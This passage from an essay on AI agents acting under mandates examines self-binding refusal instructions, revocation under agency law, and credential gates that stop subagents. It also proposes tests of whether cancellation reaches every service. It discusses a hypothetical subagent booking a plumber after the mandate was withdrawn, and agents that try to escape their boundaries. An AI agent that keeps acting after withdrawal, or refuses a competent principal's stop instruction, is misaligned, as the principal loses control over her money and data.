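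The interviews also showed that professionals found it hard to decide when to activate a directive, that the document was not always accessible in a crisis, and that some patients were disappointed when staff didn't follow it. Several of these problems are also common with living wills. The legal procedure was also long and complicated, which is a drawback for a directive meant to allow early treatment. Each safeguard makes doctors less likely to override a competent refusal, but it also uses up some of the time the directive was supposed to save.

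Patients seem more favorable than many ethicists. Van Melle and colleagues cite a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, in which 69 percent wanted a self-binding clause in their own directive. Among the 565 who explained their views, 82 percent were in favor and 12 percent against. These respondents were considering a hypothetical document. The Dutch patients had real directives, but the researchers found them through professionals who took part in the study, so anyone who had come to resent their directive and left treatment would probably not have been asked. Neither source can show how often people are later glad to have been overruled.

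### Refusing one's own later instructions

A user might want to bind herself in the same way. She could tell her AI agent never to move money into a betting account, even if she later asks it to, or not to let her cancel the mandate during a manic episode.

American agency law rejects the second instruction. Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke her attorney's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. The exception is a power given as security, which protects someone else's interest. For example, a borrower who authorizes a lender to sell her car if she stops paying can't withdraw that authority when she falls behind. A company could not use this exception merely by writing "irrevocable" into its terms, because a mandate to pay household bills doesn't secure anything the principal owes the company.

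An instruction to refuse certain requests is different, because the AI agent does less when it refuses. If she asks it to transfer $5,000 to a betting site and it declines, she can still log in to her bank and do it herself. The refusal only delays her, and many people would value that delay.

A competent principal may still overrule such an instruction, and an AI agent has none of the Dutch safeguards for deciding that she isn't competent. It can't examine her, and there is no second psychiatrist or judge. With a waiting period, the agent doesn't have to decide whether she is competent. For example, she could instruct it in advance to hold any transfer to a betting site for 48 hours and to tell her sister about it. The delay gives an impulse time to pass, and if she still wants the transfer afterward, the agent makes it.

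An instruction to stop should take effect immediately. The worst result of obeying it too quickly is usually a bill paid late. A person who wants a firmer commitment can put her savings in a fixed-term deposit. The bank can then refuse to release the money early because it has its own contract with her. An AI agent that claimed to act for her would have no independent ground for refusing to stop.

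### Withdrawals that stop partway

Stopping one AI agent may not stop all the software working on a task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the risks of AI agents. If a user withdraws consent in the middle of a task, another agent further down the chain may carry on, and companies may already have stored her data. In one of the report's examples, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address.

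Suppose the woman's AI agent has asked a second agent to find a plumber. She cancels the mandate and her own agent stops immediately, but the second agent never gets the message and books a $150 visit the next morning. If her agent was allowed to involve others, the closest rule for human agents makes whoever appointed a subagent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. That would give her a claim against the company behind her agent, assuming the law treated the company as her attorney. The plumber, who did not know she had cancelled, would probably be entitled to rely on the booking.

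Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, start from the rule Roberts encountered, that withdrawal ends an AI agent's actual authority but not the apparent authority on which outsiders rely. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man had let a trader believe that someone could act for him. The man then became insane, which ended the actual authority, but he was still bound to the trader, who did not know about the insanity. An AI agent may deal with far more traders, and letters or emails to each of them would arrive too late.

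They propose a system in which each participating company runs a software gate that checks an AI agent's credential before letting it do anything. When the principal withdraws, a central control system notifies every gate. It also cancels every credential derived from the original, so the agent looking for a plumber would lose its authority without a separate instruction. A gate that misses the message still stops accepting the credential when it expires, so if credentials last ten minutes, a company can't rely on a cancelled one for longer than that.

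Short lifetimes mean the system has to renew credentials constantly, and a fault in the renewal would also stop the payments she wants. Under the proposal, companies that join can agree by contract that a recorded withdrawal counts as notice to them, but it would take legislation for it to count as notice to anyone else. Blycha and colleagues also list testing as remaining work.

Their most useful suggestion may be to record two times for every withdrawal: when the authority legally ended and when the software stopped. Engineers can make software stop very quickly. NVIDIA says its hardware can take just milliseconds to isolate an AI agent that tries to escape its boundaries. But isolating the woman's agent at 9:41 p.m. would not notify her insurer, and an offer the agent had already sent could still be accepted the next day.

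The Ninth Circuit did not expect the defendants to check the lawyer's authority before each message. That is sensible when checking requires a phone call and an awkward conversation. When both sides use software, a check takes a fraction of a second, so there is less reason to excuse an insurer that skips it. Lawmakers could require a check at the moment of signing for irreversible acts and keep the ordinary rule for everyday transactions, such as hiring a plumber or buying groceries.

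### Testing the off switch

A company can easily demonstrate that its AI agent stops when a user presses a button. A proper test would connect test accounts to dozens of services, let the agent hire other agents, and send cancellations at random moments, including halfway through a purchase or while a service was offline. The testers would then record everything any of the software did afterwards and when each outside company learned of the cancellation.

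Average results would hide the failures that matter. If each of twenty services independently receives a cancellation 99 percent of the time, all twenty receive it in only

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent

of cases, so nearly one withdrawal in five misses somebody. Rare failures also take many trials to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one cancellation in a thousand fails, testers would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure. The company should publish the longest delays as well as the typical one, and count how many of the late acts could not be reversed.

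The test has to include people too. Researchers could ask users a year after they signed up which AI agents still had access to their money, then compare the answers with the actual permissions. They could also ask users to end one of the mandates, and count how many managed it without help and how many believed they had ended it when they had only deleted the app. For incapacity, researchers would test the sister. She would start with the woman's locked phone, a stack of mail and a valid power of attorney, and they would time how long she took to find and stop the AI agent.
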